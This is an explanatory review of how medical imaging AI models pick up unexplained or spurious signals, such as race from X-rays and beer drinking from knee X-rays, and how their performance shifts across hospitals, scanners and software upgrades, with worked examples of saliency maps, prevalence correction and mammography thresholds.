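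### Race recognised from X-rays

Most radiologists believe they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race. AUCs were 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT, and 0.81 on mammograms. The X-ray and CT AUCs stayed high at hospitals that had supplied no training data.

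The team defined race as a social category, so they had no particular anatomical sign to look for and tested the obvious explanations instead. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the diseases recorded for each patient gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65. Dimming the brightest parts of the X-ray, which are mostly bone, left an AUC of 0.96 for identifying Black patients in MIMIC-CXR. Networks trained on scans from a single hospital or a single type of machine also predicted race well.

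The low scores for recorded traits are weaker evidence than they seem. Body-mass index is one number, while an X-ray shows where the fat lies, so a network could learn more about body build from the image than the regression could from the records. The regression also left out the settings used for each exposure, and *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that such settings affect these predictions. In heart MRI, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that networks still predicted race accurately after the researchers removed the heart from the images, and did worse on images cropped tightly around the heart. Heat maps highlighted fat under the skin and image artefacts. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022), which used more than 500,000 heart ultrasound videos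 from two health systems, concludes that networks predict demographic traits through confounders.

Body fat and imaging settings therefore probably contribute to the signal, but nobody has shown that they account for an AUC above 0.95 on chest X-rays. The signal recurs at new hospitals, but its source is still unknown.

### Beer, refried beans and knee X-rays

A negative control is a target that should not be predictable from the scan. In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. The dataset had over 25,000 X-rays, too many for chance to explain these results. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports the researchers'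 view that the models had not found "a hidden truth about beans or beer" in the knee.

A network predicted from knee X-rays whether people drank beer, with an AUC of 0.73. The researchers attribute this to differences in X-ray equipment and markers between the clinics where patients had their scans. Diet varies between places and between groups of people, so a network that recognises the clinic has a clue to a patient's diet. To produce that AUC alone, a feature that is either present or absent would have to be 46 percentage points more common in one group than in the other. The network more likely combined several weaker clues, some of which may have been biological, since a knee X-ray also gives hints about sex, age and weight. Hill says in Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* that a network prevented from learning one of these clues will learn another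 that it had previously ignored.

A negative control provides a baseline. Suppose a team reports an AUC of 0.70 for predicting a gene mutation from knee X-rays in this archive. Since the same method gives 0.73 for predicting whether patients drink beer, 0.70 is poor evidence that the mutation affects the knee. The comparison is fair only if the control is about as closely linked to clinic, machine and type of patient as the mutation is. A control with no such links would score 0.50 even in an archive full of artefacts, which would wrongly reassure the team.

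### Tumour mutations on ultrasound and CT

Predicting a tumour's mutations from a scan could spare patients a biopsy, but Kong and Ban's review of gynaecological cancers showed that researchers often have only a loose idea of how a mutation would change the image. In *A combined model integrating deep learning, radiomics, and clinical ultrasound features*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to detect BRAF V600E, a mutation that keeps a growth signal switched on, in papillary thyroid cancer. All the patients also had Hashimoto's thyroiditis, a chronic inflammation of the thyroid. The team developed its models on 608 nodules from one Chinese hospital and tested them on 109 nodules from three others.

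One model used radiomics, in which people write formulas in advance to measure a tumour's shape, brightness and texture. Software calculated 1,208 such measurements for each nodule, and the team kept the most useful. Another model used features that a neural network had learned. These are the AUCs:

| Model | Training nodules | Held-back nodules, same hospital | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
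| Hand-defined features | 0.742 | 0.721 | 0.518 |
| Network features | 0.805 | 0.776 | 0.704 |
| Both | 0.857 | 0.847 | 0.773 |
| Both, plus clinical and ultrasound findings | 0.895 | 0.864 | 0.815 |

The model using hand-defined features did no better than chance at the other hospitals (95% confidence interval 0.391 to 0.643), which could not be foreseen from its test at the first hospital. Its accuracy at the other hospitals was 70.6%, but calling every nodule positive would have been right 75% of the time, because 82 of the 109 nodules had the mutation.

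The drop could mean that the hand-defined features were artefacts, or that they measured a real texture in the tissue that other ultrasound machines display differently. The second explanation is plausible because the study used nine models of machine. Either way, the model is useless at the new hospitals.

The result is also evidence against the idea that features with a written definition are safer than those a network learns. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Human papillomavirus (HPV) prediction for oropharyngeal cancer based on CT*, found something similar when they predicted whether throat cancers were linked to HPV. Their combined model had an AUC of 0.791 on 1,453 scans, but 0.581 on 81 patients from another collection, where network features alone reached 0.700. However, they repeated cross-validation within those 81 patients, which normally means training new models on about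 65 of them at a time. The lower figures may therefore reflect the small sample, and they are weak evidence about whether the original model would work elsewhere. Other groups that Chen and colleagues cite reached AUCs of 0.73 and 0.88 on outside data, so CT probably contains some information about HPV.

### Breast cancer risk in a mammogram

The best-supported example of a signal that radiologists don't routinely read is a woman's future risk of breast cancer. Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* describes a 2019 study in which Constance Lehman, Regina Barzilay and colleagues used mammograms from about 40,000 women to predict cancer over the next five years. Their model did substantially better than the standard risk calculation when tested on about 4,000 of the women.

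In 2022, Yala and colleagues tested a successor, Mirai, at seven hospitals in five countries. Its concordance index ranged from 0.75 to 0.84. This index is similar to the AUC but accounts for time. It is the share of usable pairs in which the woman who developed cancer sooner had the higher score. The researchers calculated it separately for each hospital, so differences between hospitals could not have raised it. To produce these results, an artefact would have had to distinguish future cancer patients from other women within all seven hospitals, which is much less likely than an artefact confined to one archive.

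The result also has some known biology behind it, since dense breast tissue raises the risk of cancer and shows on a mammogram. It is less clear what else the model detects. Some cancers diagnosed within five years are already present on the first mammogram, so the model may partly be detecting small tumours that radiologists missed. That would still be a real signal, but a woman with a tumour needs tests now, while a woman at high risk may need more frequent screening.

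### Matching patients on scanner and hospital

Matching removes the advantage a model gets from known artefacts. Researchers choose disease-free patients whose ages, scanners and other recorded details resemble those of the diseased patients, so these details no longer predict the diagnosis. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) did this with a model trained on hip X-rays in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. The image features that predicted fractures also identified the scanner model perfectly (AUC 1.00) and predicted whether a doctor had marked the X-ray order as a priority (AUC 0.79).

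| Recorded details matched between patients with and without fractures | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body-mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All of these, plus scanner and other hospital records | 0.52 |

The last figure has a confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so there is no good evidence that this model detected fractures. But fractures do show on X-rays. When Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a detector built by Gale and others, its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching, although they had fewer details to match on. A failed matching test is therefore evidence against one model, not evidence that the scan contains no sign of the disease. The two are easy to confuse when the mechanism is unknown.

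Matching patients can control only for characteristics that were recorded, and it can also hide a real biological signal. For example, bones become thinner with age and then break more easily, so matching patients by age removes some of the difference in bone that a good model might use.

A model that relies on true facts about the patient can still mislead doctors who don't know it is doing so. Suppose 3% of patients have a fracture and a recent fall triples the odds. The model flags a patient only because something in the image reveals the fall, so its flag also triples the odds. A doctor who knows about the fall and treats the flag as separate evidence multiplies the odds by nine and estimates a 22% chance of fracture, when the correct figure is 8.5%. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this kind of double counting by combining the image model's output with patient data as if the two were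 independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together. The combination ranked patients only slightly worse, but the error in an individual patient's probability can be much larger, as in the example above.

### Masking and editing the image

Researchers can mask part of an image to find out where the information is. It matters whether they train a new network on masked images or only test an existing one on them. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the race study, reports both approaches. The researchers divided chest X-rays into nine squares and trained new networks with one square blacked out. The AUC for distinguishing White patients from others was 0.90 or 0.91, whichever square they removed. With only one square visible, it was 0.87 or 0.88 for the squares in the top row and 0.60 for the one at the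 bottom centre.

This rules out a marker in one corner as the only clue, but not image processing, since Zech and colleagues could identify a hospital from most of the small regions they tested. The race study also trained networks on X-rays filtered to leave only fine detail. These networks still predicted race well, even though the researchers could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays. Such a spread-out signal might come from the body or from the machine.

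Covering part of an image after a network has been trained tests whether the network depends on that part. When Gichoya and colleagues hid the regions that heat maps had highlighted, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. Even a large fall would be hard to interpret, since the network may do badly simply because its training images had no black rectangles.

Editing avoids some of this by changing one feature and leaving the rest of the image alone. DeGrave and colleagues did this by swapping the letter markers between two patients' X-rays. A disease can't be moved as easily as a marker, so *RoentMod* uses an image generator to add one abnormality to a clear chest X-ray, and its developers compare a model's predictions before and after. Adding one disease often raised the predicted probability of others. That may reveal a shortcut, because diseases that occur together in the archive can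 become clues to each other. But fluid in the lungs can look like pneumonia, so some increase may be reasonable. The generator also learned from existing scans and may have changed more than its developers intended.

Editing one feature of a scan while leaving the rest unchanged can show that the feature affects the model's output. Determining whether the feature is a sign of the disease requires evidence beyond experiments on the model.

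### Looking for the signal in the body

To show that an unexplained signal is biological, researchers need a measurement that doesn't come from the scan. For a tumour, this could be a laboratory test of the tissue by people who haven't seen the images. If the model's score correlates with the laboratory result among patients scanned on the same machine, differences between machines can't explain the correlation. The link could still be indirect, because sicker patients may have more abnormal tissue and also lie differently in the scanner.

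Part of the thyroid study's combined model has a plausible biological explanation. The BRAF V600E mutation promotes invasion, and other research has linked it to tumours that grow beyond the thyroid. Doctors can see this growth on ultrasound, and it was one of the findings that contributed most to the model, which held up best at the other hospitals. Nobody has yet supplied such an explanation for the texture measurements.

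### How a heat map is made

Many researchers try to tell a biological signal from an artefact by using a heat map to find which part of the image the model used. A common method, Grad-CAM, works from the network's last set of image features. For an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, these features typically form several hundred seven-by-seven grids. Each number in a grid is the strength of one learned pattern in one part of the image.

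Grad-CAM first calculates how much the disease score $z$ would change if each number in grid $A^k$ rose slightly, and averages the result over the $N$ cells of that grid. This gives the grid a weight:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds the weighted grids together and sets any negative total to zero:

$$M_{ij} = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

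If two grids have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, a cell with values of 3 and 1 gets a heat of 1.3. A cell with values of 0 and 4 totals −0.8, but negative totals are set to zero, so it gets no heat. The software then stretches the seven-by-seven grid of heat values over the whole X-ray and adds colour. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, enough to include a rib, some lung and the edge of a tube.

The map doesn't show what the network responded to in the highlighted region, as Cinà and colleagues concede. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) makes the same point. If the hottest part of a pneumonia X-ray is a patch of lung, the network may have responded to the haze of an infection, the outline of the heart beside it, or a texture left by the X-ray machine. Doctors tend to assume it responded to the feature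 they would have looked for. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, complains in Undark that people choose the picture that "looks like what they wanted to see in the first place". Software can draw a heat map for any network. Dartmouth Health, for example, illustrates the knee study with a heat map for the prediction about refried beans.

Some saliency methods also fail a more basic test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, which destroyed its ability to classify pictures. A map that explained the network's reasoning should have changed completely. Maps from two methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, changed very little and still traced the outlines of the objects. A simple edge-finding program, which has no access to the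 network, produced similar pictures. Plain Grad-CAM passed, which means that its maps depend on what the network has learned, but the network may still have learned a shortcut.

### The dispute over explanation

Ghassemi and her co-authors conclude that current explanations offer false reassurance when applied to individual patients, and that hospitals should rely on thorough validation. London's argument from medical practice supports this conclusion. Barzilay also thinks that doctors can use a model without understanding it, as they already do with MRI machines. In Undark, she asks why patients should forgo the benefit of patterns too subtle for the human eye.

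DeGrave and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from their COVID-19 experiments. Because some shortcuts also work at new hospitals, they think a model's decisions must be explained before it is used clinically. In a 2023 study, members of the same group applied this approach to skin cancer classifiers. They used an image generator to alter photographs until a classifier changed its answer, and asked dermatologists to describe the difference. The classifiers responded to pigment patterns within the lesion, as dermatologists do, but also to the photograph's colour balance and the texture of the surrounding skin.

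DeGrave's group and Ghassemi's disagree less than they seem to, because the strongest evidence from DeGrave's group comes from changing images and measuring the effect, which is a form of testing. Ghassemi and her co-authors object mainly to inferring a model's reasons from a picture in a single patient's case. Their objection is persuasive, but it is not a reason for developers to skip experiments that could expose a shortcut across thousands of scans.

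Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects both heat maps and unexplained models for high-stakes decisions. She argued in 2019 that an explanation added afterwards can't be fully faithful, because if it always matched the model, it would be the same as the model. She wants developers to build systems whose reasoning people can follow from the start. Barnett, Rudin and colleagues built such a network for mammograms in 2021. It compares the edge of a breast mass with examples it has learned and bases its prediction of cancer on the type of edge. If the network classifies an edge as spiky, a radiologist can check whether it is. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* describes another method, which feeds radiologists' recorded eye movements into a chest X-ray model.

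These designs make most sense for diseases whose signs experts can name. A network confined to the edges of masses could not have found whatever Mirai detects in breasts that look normal, and one guided by where radiologists look will tend to miss signs in places they never check. If a sign has not yet been described, developers must either give up the possible gain in accuracy or accept a model they can't yet explain.

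### Comparing heat maps across a whole test set

Some newer methods analyse heat maps as data instead of having people judge them by eye. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents one called OSCAR. To check whether a model that detects fluid around the lungs uses the patient's sex as a shortcut, OSCAR needs two more networks. One is trained to detect fluid on images in which fluid is equally common in men and women, and the other is trained to predict sex.

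They make heat maps from all three networks for every test image, divide each map into regions and rank the regions by average heat. The median rank of each region across the test set gives one list per network. If the suspect model relies on sex, its list should resemble the sex network's list by more than their shared resemblance to the balanced model would explain. The measure is a partial correlation. With $r_{TS}$ for the correlation between the suspect model and the sex network, and $r_{TB}$ and $r_{SB}$ for the correlation of each with the balanced model:

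$$\rho = \frac{r_{TS} - r_{TB}\,r_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{SB}^2)}}$$

Correlations of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, for example, give a partial correlation of 0.72.

Achara and colleagues trained the suspect model on 10,000 CheXpert X-rays, all but 50 of which showed either a woman with fluid or a man without it. The partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 with one type of network and 0.76 to 0.80 with another. When they added more men with fluid and women without it, the correlation moved towards zero and the model became more accurate for the patients on whom it had been least accurate. The method therefore responds to the size of a shortcut that the researchers deliberately built in. The regions involved were spread widely across the X-ray, perhaps because of shadows from breast tissue, though the researchers caution that this may not explain how the networks work.

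Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to find diseases on chest X-rays, then showed that its internal features could identify Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. They inferred that such models are likely to use race in their diagnoses. But Achara and colleagues could recover sex from the internal features of both their suspect model (AUC 0.924) and their balanced model (0.909), although the balanced model relied on sex far less. As with Müller and Berens's rebalanced networks, a model's internal features can contain such information even when the model relies on it little.

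OSCAR needs images that line up with each other. Like most methods for removing shortcuts, it also needs a record of the suspected attribute for every patient, because the third network has to learn to predict that attribute. Its results are correlations, so they identify suspect regions but don't prove that the model depends on them.

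## How performance changes between hospitals and over time

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. It can make a model perform worse at a new hospital, as may have happened to the thyroid model with hand-defined features, or at the same hospital a few years later. Some shifts do little harm, and simple arithmetic corrects one common kind. Others ruin a model's results even though the scans look much the same to a radiologist.

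### Five kinds of shift

Let $x$ stand for a scan and $y$ for its label. The probability of finding a particular scan and label together at a hospital splits in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the prevalence, $p(x \mid y)$ is how the scans of diseased or healthy patients look, and $p(x)$ is the mix of scans the hospital produces. The model is trained to estimate $p(y \mid x)$, the chance of the label given the scan. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) distinguish five kinds of shift by what changes.

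| Kind of shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition (the images) | $p(x \mid y)$, and with it $p(x)$ | A hospital buys a new scanner or lowers the X-ray dose |
| Population (the patients) | $p(x)$, while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same | A clinic's patients are older than those in the archive |
| Prevalence | $p(y)$, while $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same | A model moves from a referral hospital to a screening programme |
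| Annotation (the labelling practice) | $p(y \mid x)$, for the same scans | Radiologists at one hospital call a faint haze pneumonia and those at another don't |
| Manifestation (the disease or its treatment) | $p(x \mid y)$ | A new drug changes how tumours look |

Acquisition and manifestation shifts both alter $p(x \mid y)$, but for different reasons. Castro and colleagues separate them by adding $z$, the patient's actual anatomy, which nobody observes directly:

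$$p(x \mid y) = \sum_z p(x \mid z)\,p(z \mid y)$$

The disease first alters the anatomy, $p(z \mid y)$, and the machine then makes an image of that anatomy, $p(x \mid z)$. Scans and labels alone can show that diseased scans look different at a new hospital, but not which step is responsible. Scanning the same patients on both hospitals' machines would isolate the second step. The first step is part of the disease mechanism, and where researchers understand that mechanism poorly, they have little basis for predicting when this step will change.

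Moving a model between hospitals usually involves several kinds of shift at once. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, compared six public collections of chest X-rays and found statistically significant differences in every distribution they examined. An enlarged heart was labelled on 2.5% of the X-rays from the NIH and 22.6% of those from Hanoi. "No finding" was labelled on 10.0% of the Stanford X-rays and 53.8% of the NIH ones, a gap that probably reflects differences in labelling as well as in patients.

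### What causes the label

Castro and colleagues argue that developers can't tell which shifts in the data to worry about until they know whether the disease causes the image or the image causes the label. Their test is to imagine editing the image before anyone labels it. If a radiologist labels the scan by looking at it, the edit could change the label, so the image causes the label. If the label comes from a biopsy, the edit wouldn't change it, and the label stands in for the disease, which caused the image.

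In one example, a model learns from close-up photographs of skin lesions. If the labels are biopsy results for melanoma, the disease causes the image, but if they are a dermatologist's visual judgements of "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant", the image causes the label. The photographs may be identical in both cases.

When the disease causes the image, the prevalence of the disease can change independently of how it looks on a scan, so a change in prevalence may leave $p(x \mid y)$ intact. When the image causes the label, the mix of scans, $p(x)$, can change without affecting how radiologists read them, $p(y \mid x)$. A different mix of patients then does no damage in principle, because the same scan would still get the same label. This holds only if the training archive included scans like the new ones, so it is not guaranteed when a model trained on adults is used on children.

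Fewer people have cancer in a screening programme than in a cancer hospital, so the same small spot on a lung scan is less likely to be cancer there. A model trained to predict whether a biopsy finds cancer should therefore give the spot a lower probability in the screening programme. If the model was trained to predict whether a radiologist sees a nodule, the right answer is the same in both places.

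The causal direction also affects how a new hospital can use unlabelled scans, which it usually has in large numbers. If the disease causes the image, diseased and healthy scans may form separate clusters, and unlabelled scans can help a model find the boundary between them. If the image causes the label, a model cannot, in theory, learn how radiologists would read scans from more unlabelled examples, although Castro and colleagues say these can still help somewhat with training in practice.

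Labels taken from written reports don't fit clearly into either category. A radiologist's conclusion depends on the image but may also depend on a blood test, and the archive seldom records how much each contributed. Developers using the large chest X-ray collections therefore often can't be sure which corrections are valid.

### Correcting for a change in prevalence

Suppose a model trained on an archive with a disease prevalence of 50% gives a scan an output of 0.80, the correct probability for that archive. The hospital now using the model has a prevalence of 1%.

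The odds of disease change here as they do after a flag, except that the multiplier is the scan's likelihood ratio, which is how much more common such a scan is among diseased people than among healthy ones:

$$\frac{p(\text{disease} \mid x)}{p(\text{healthy} \mid x)} = \frac{p(\text{disease})}{p(\text{healthy})} \times \frac{p(x \mid \text{disease})}{p(x \mid \text{healthy})}$$

An output of 0.80 means odds of 0.80 to 0.20, or 4. At a prevalence of 50%, the odds before the scan were 1, so the likelihood ratio is 4. At the new hospital, the odds before the scan are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 4 to 99, which is a probability of 4/103, or about 3.9%. A doctor who read the original output as this patient's probability of disease would overestimate the risk about twentyfold.

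For any output $p$, with $\pi$ for the old prevalence and $\pi'$ for the new one, the corrected value is

$$p' = \frac{p\,\dfrac{\pi'}{\pi}}{p\,\dfrac{\pi'}{\pi} + (1-p)\,\dfrac{1-\pi'}{1-\pi}}$$

Developers who can retrain the model can instead weight each training case by the new frequency of its label divided by its old frequency. Here a diseased case would get a weight of 0.01/0.50, or 0.02, and a healthy one 0.99/0.50, or 1.98.

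The correction lowers every output but keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. Sensitivity and specificity don't change either, as long as the hospital converts its threshold by the same formula.

All of this requires the new prevalence. An epidemiological study may supply it, or the hospital can estimate it from the model's own flags. If a model with sensitivity $Se$ and specificity $Sp$ flags a share $f$ of the new patients, then $f = \pi' Se + (1-\pi')(1-Sp)$, and therefore

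$$\pi' = \frac{f - (1-Sp)}{Se - (1-Sp)}$$

If a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity and flags 14% of patients, the estimated prevalence is (0.14 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 5%. This calculation doesn't require anyone to label the scans. But if a new scanner has raised the false positive rate from 10% to 14%, the model could flag 14% of patients in a group with no disease, and the formula would still give 5%.

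### When the appearance of disease changes

The prevalence correction works only if diseased and healthy scans look as they did in the archive. Suppose the scan with an output of 0.80 contains a certain texture. In the archive, 20% of diseased patients and 5% of healthy ones had this texture, which gave the likelihood ratio of 4. The table shows four possible situations at the new hospital, where the prevalence is 1%.

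| At the new hospital | Diseased with the texture | Healthy with the texture | Likelihood ratio | True probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else has changed | 20% | 5% | 4 | 3.9% |
| The scanner produces the texture in healthy tissue | 20% | 20% | 1 | 1.0% |
| A treatment removes the texture from most diseased tissue | 2% | 5% | 0.4 | 0.4% |
| Sharper images separate the groups better | 40% | 2% | 20 | 16.8% |

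The model outputs 0.80 in every row, which the correction turns into 3.9%. Since the output and the prevalence are the same each time, no formula using only those two numbers can be right in all four cases. The hospital would need its own labelled scans or independent knowledge of how the change affected the texture.

Castro and colleagues say that engineers can't correct a manifestation shift without strong assumptions about its form. They also see no clear solution for an annotation shift, other than agreeing on definitions and relabelling some of the scans. Acquisition shifts are easier to correct, because engineers can align scans from different machines, standardise their brightness or train a network to convert one machine's images into another's. These methods help with differences that engineers can measure, but if a model relies on a texture that nobody can explain, they can't predict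 whether a new scanner setting would preserve or erase it.

### Measured losses at new hospitals

External validation means testing a model on patients from an institution that supplied no training data. The best-known summary of such tests in radiology is a 2022 review by Yu and colleagues. Of the 86 algorithms reviewed, 81% did worse on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUC, according to *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025). Some of the 86 would have done worse even if all hospitals were identical, because when a developer publishes the version with the best internal score, that score is partly due to luck.

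Suleman and colleagues looked for newer studies that tested the same model on both internal and external CT or MRI data. They found 342 records published between January 2022 and June 2025 and kept six studies. They most often rejected studies for having no external validation.

| Task | Internal result | External result |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, influenza or neither, chest CT | AUC 0.91, specificity 87.2% | AUC 0.90, specificity 91.2% |
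| Prostate cancer, MRI | AUC 0.95, specificity 68% | AUC 0.91, specificity 67% |
| Cancer spread to bone, CT | Accuracy 92.3% | Accuracy 91.1% |
| Multiple sclerosis, brain MRI | AUC 0.95 | AUC 0.933 |
| Nasopharynx MRI | AUC 0.92, specificity 91% | AUC 0.88, specificity 92.8% |
| Neck fracture, CT | Sensitivity 85%, specificity 94% | Sensitivity 86%, specificity 70% |

The median fall in AUC was about 0.03, much less alarming than the 2022 figures, but only four studies gave both AUCs. Suleman and colleagues write that external performance was consistently lower, although specificity rose in two of their six studies. (Their summary also lists the nasopharynx study as a test for prostate cancer, so it needs some care.)

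The neck fracture model had by far the largest loss in performance. It kept its sensitivity among older trauma patients but raised false alarms in 30% of those without a fracture, compared with 6% before. Suleman and colleagues suggest that age-related changes in anatomy or differences in scan quality may explain this. They also rate the study at high risk of bias because it selected 50 patients with fractures and 50 without. If the 30% figure comes from those 50 patients without fractures, its margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the increase in false alarms is still substantial.

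The multiple sclerosis model did well partly because its developers added artificial lesions to the training images. Without them, its external AUC was 0.836 instead of 0.933. Suleman and colleagues also think that training on several hospitals' data reduced the losses in performance. That seems likely, but six studies of six different diseases can't establish it.

#### Models that did as well or better elsewhere

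A model can even score higher at a new hospital than at its own. Ian Pan and colleagues trained networks to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays, using either the NIH collection or X-rays from Rhode Island Hospital. Ridley, in *Accuracy of AI algorithms may drop with independent data*, gives the AUCs for their larger network:

| Training data | NIH test | Rhode Island test |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.900 | 0.924 |
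| Rhode Island | 0.855 | 0.960 |

The network trained at the NIH scored 0.900 on the NIH test and 0.924 on the Rhode Island test. A network trained in Rhode Island scored 0.960 on the same Rhode Island X-rays, so the NIH network did 0.036 worse than the local model even though its own score rose. The score probably rose because the Rhode Island test was easier or had cleaner labels. The Rhode Island network's score fell from 0.960 to 0.855 on the NIH test, which overstates the loss from moving. The NIH's own network scored only 0.900 there, so the comparable loss is 0.045. Many external validations report only one model's scores at two places, which mixes up the model's loss with the difference in difficulty between the tests.

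*Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a meta-analysis of models that detect age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the retina, found no statistically significant difference in sensitivity or specificity between studies with external validation and those without. Pooled sensitivity was 91% in the nine studies with external validation and 90% in the five without, and specificity was 94% and 91%. Because the two groups of studies tested different models, the comparison doesn't show how any one model's performance changes at a new clinic.

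Breast screening provides stronger evidence that a model can work well across sites. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography model on archived images from 115,973 women at five British screening services. They counted every cancer that doctors found within 39 months, including those found at the next screen. The model found 54.1% of these cancers, and the first radiologist found 43.7%. The model's specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2% for the radiologist. The result held at all five services, despite differences in their patients, equipment and reading practices.

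### Software upgrades and old thresholds

Even in that study, the AI's recall rate, meaning the share of women it would have called back for further tests, differed between two models of Hologic mammography machine. It was 6.3% on the older model and 10.9% on the newer one. Only 4,692 of the mammograms came from the newer model, so it had little effect on the overall result.

Kelly and colleagues then ran the model on new mammograms at 12 London sites, without letting it affect any woman's care. They had chosen its threshold using images from 2016, while the new ones were from 2023. In roughly the first two weeks, the model would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the team raised the threshold using the new data, the model's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, still higher than the readers' 4.7% at both services.

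The AUC, however, was 0.98 on both the old and the new images. If a change in the images adds the same amount to every woman's score, the ranking of the women and therefore the AUC stay the same, but many more healthy women cross a fixed threshold. An AUC from an external validation can therefore be high even when the model, as installed, would overwhelm a clinic with false alarms. The figure from live use is also based on only 73 cancers.

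A more abrupt change appeared in archived mammograms from a Scottish screening programme, taken from 2016 to 2019. At the threshold its vendor supplied, a commercial AI model would have recalled 48% of the women, compared with the programme's actual recall rate of 5%. The vendor set a new threshold for the site, which gave monthly recall rates of 8% to 13% for the earlier part of the period. The rates then jumped to between 24% and 39%, on dates that differed between mammography machines and coincided with an upgrade of the machines' own software. The AI software stayed the same throughout, and the first human reader's recall rate changed little. With separate thresholds for images from before and after the upgrade, the model would have recalled 13% of women overall and found 91% of the cancers that screening had detected.

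*A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which recalls increased and an upgrade had changed the sharpness of the images in a way hardly visible to the human eye. The paper describes the increase in recalls as about fourfold, but its monthly figures show a rise closer to threefold. Manufacturers process mammograms to suit human viewers, for example by sharpening edges and reducing noise. A radiologist can ignore a slight change in sharpness, but a network that has learned to associate fine, sharp detail with cancer may respond to it on every image.

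Changes of this kind are probably common. Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 British mammography systems and found seven models of machine, each running between two and seven versions of its software. Siemens machines used between 80% and 150% of the standard X-ray dose, and one screening centre had image processing settings that the audit found nowhere else. One medical physics department tested 26 Hologic machines over 14 years and found between two and six software versions in use at the same time. The audit didn't run any AI on the images, so it doesn't show how often these differences affect AI performance.

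Training archives also lag behind the equipment. In Britain, women are screened every three years, so developers who want to be sure that a mammogram is normal have to wait for the next one. Their newest confirmed normal images are therefore about three years old before training starts, and hospitals will have upgraded some of the machines by then. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* lists other things that change over time, including scanning protocols, patient populations, treatments and how departments organise their work. According to the review, these changes can gradually reduce a model's performance even if it passed every test at installation. A gradual decline is harder to notice than the Scottish jump, especially since Kelly and colleagues found that recall rates already varied a good deal from week to week.

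### One threshold for three machines

A separate threshold for each machine fixes the problem only if the model still ranks patients correctly. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested this with a commercial model on 22,673 mammograms from six Swiss screening sites. The model scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. Its median score was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE machines and 3 on Philips machines. Among cancers found at screening, the medians were 75, 74 and 28. Differences in the women's age, breast density and family history didn't explain the gap.

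The researchers used the Youden index to choose the thresholds with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. They chose one threshold, 23, for all the mammograms together, and then one for each machine.

| | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 74 | 35 | 21 |
| Sensitivity, shared threshold | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% |
| Specificity, shared threshold | 76.9% | 95.4% | 77.6% |
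| Own threshold | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Sensitivity, own threshold | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% |
| Specificity, own threshold | 87.6% | 92.0% | 83.1% |

With the shared threshold, the model flagged 23 of the 35 cancers on Philips machines. With a threshold of 16, it flagged four of the 12 it had missed. Using separate thresholds for the three machines also reduced the overall share of mammograms flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%.

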